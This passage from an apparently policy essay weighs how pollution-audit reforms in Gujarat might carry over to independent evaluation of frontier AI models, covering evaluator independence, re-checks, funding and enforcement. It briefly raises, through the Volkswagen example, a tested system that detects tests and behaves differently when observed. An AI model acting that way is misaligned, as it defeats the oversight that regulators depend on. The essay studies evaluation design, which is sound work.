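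Boeing's inspectors had the kind of access embedded evaluators want, but they worked for the company they were checking. TÜV Rheinland was a separate company but saw very little. Evaluators with employee-like access therefore need to be independent, and independent evaluators need to check things the developer hasn't prepared for them. For a foundation model, they could compare the developer's change log with the deployment system's own records, or test the public service from an account the developer doesn't know is theirs.

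### How far the comparison with AI holds

Gujarat's auditors measured physical quantities with legal limits, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of chimney gas. An auditor who keeps reporting readings just below the limit, when re-checks keep finding twice as much, is almost certainly cheating. Physical tests can still go wrong. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that Volkswagen's cars could detect laboratory tests and run differently during them. Testers caught Volkswagen by measuring the same gases on the road, but no instrument directly measures a model's full capability.

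An honest AI evaluator can easily miss a capability. If a thorough test has an even chance of finding a dangerous capability, two honest teams that independently test a model with that capability will disagree half the time. A regulator that treated disagreement as evidence of cheating would punish honest evaluators, and an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would pay them to predict the re-checker's findings. Two teams with the same blind spots would both miss the capability and still earn the bonus because their results matched.

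Re-checks are still worth having, but they should separate two questions. The first is whether the evaluator did what its report describes. Another team can check this by examining the logs and repeating a sample of the tests on the same model snapshot. This part of Gujarat's method should work well for AI. The second is whether the tests were good enough. To check that, a regulator needs a stronger team, or a secret trial with a model it already knows to be dangerous. This is less certain to work, because an evaluator might pass the trial and still miss capabilities in other models.

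Re-checking a fifth of the 120 yearly assessments in the earlier estimate would add about $2 million a year, which is manageable. But that is only 24 re-checks, or about five for each of the five evaluators, which is too few to tell a lenient evaluator from an unlucky one. In Gujarat, by contrast, re-checkers could compare many separate pollution readings for each auditor.

Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy. In 2009 Gujarat had 42 audit firms available for several hundred plants. There are perhaps ten frontier developers, and only a few evaluators can test for a risk such as biological weapons. Once a regulator excludes evaluators with funding ties to the developer or recent jobs there, it may have only one or two left to draw from.

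Random assignment may not be essential, though. It stops the audited company from choosing or dismissing its auditor, and a public body could do the same by appointing auditors itself. Someone would then have to make sure that developers weren't lobbying the officials who made the appointments. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, an arrangement that suits embedded evaluators. It is still uncertain how independent an evaluator can be in a field so small that it will probably deal with the same developer again.

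The lesson about payment carries over most easily because it doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. A central fund can pay for tests of chimney gas or, with money from developers, tests of hacking ability. The fee also has to cover the work, because Gujarat's cheap audits often involved little actual auditing. Evaluators who are paid for two weeks of automated tests can't be expected to spend six weeks on elicitation.

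Gujarat's results also depended on the regulator's power to act. The pollution board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected about 10% of the plants at least once. By contrast, the Belfer Center's researchers found one binding action among 211 adverse findings about AI. More accurate reports to a body like CAISSI, which can't order changes, might have much less effect. The EU AI Office can order changes, but it hasn't yet built a record that would make developers expect it to do so.

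Penalties also need a threshold, and most AI capabilities have no agreed one. A pollution auditor who wants to please a client has to report a false number, which a re-check can catch, but an AI evaluator could pick an easier test or call a worrying result "limited" without reporting anything false. Regulators can make this harder by setting the tests, the computing budget and the level that counts as dangerous before an assessment begins. Even then, developers may not respond as the plants did. A factory can clean its waste water and keep making the same cloth, but a developer may not know how to remove a model's hacking ability without making the model worse at programming, and might have to restrict who can use it instead.

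A regulator could test some of this directly by appointing the evaluators for half of its assessments, letting developers choose them for the other half, and re-checking both groups in the same way. By a standard calculation, re-checking about 40 assessments in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference in false clean results as large as the one in Gujarat. That is fewer than the 120 a year in the earlier estimate. In practice the regulator would need more, because the same few evaluators and developers would appear repeatedly and the re-checks would also miss some dangerous capabilities.
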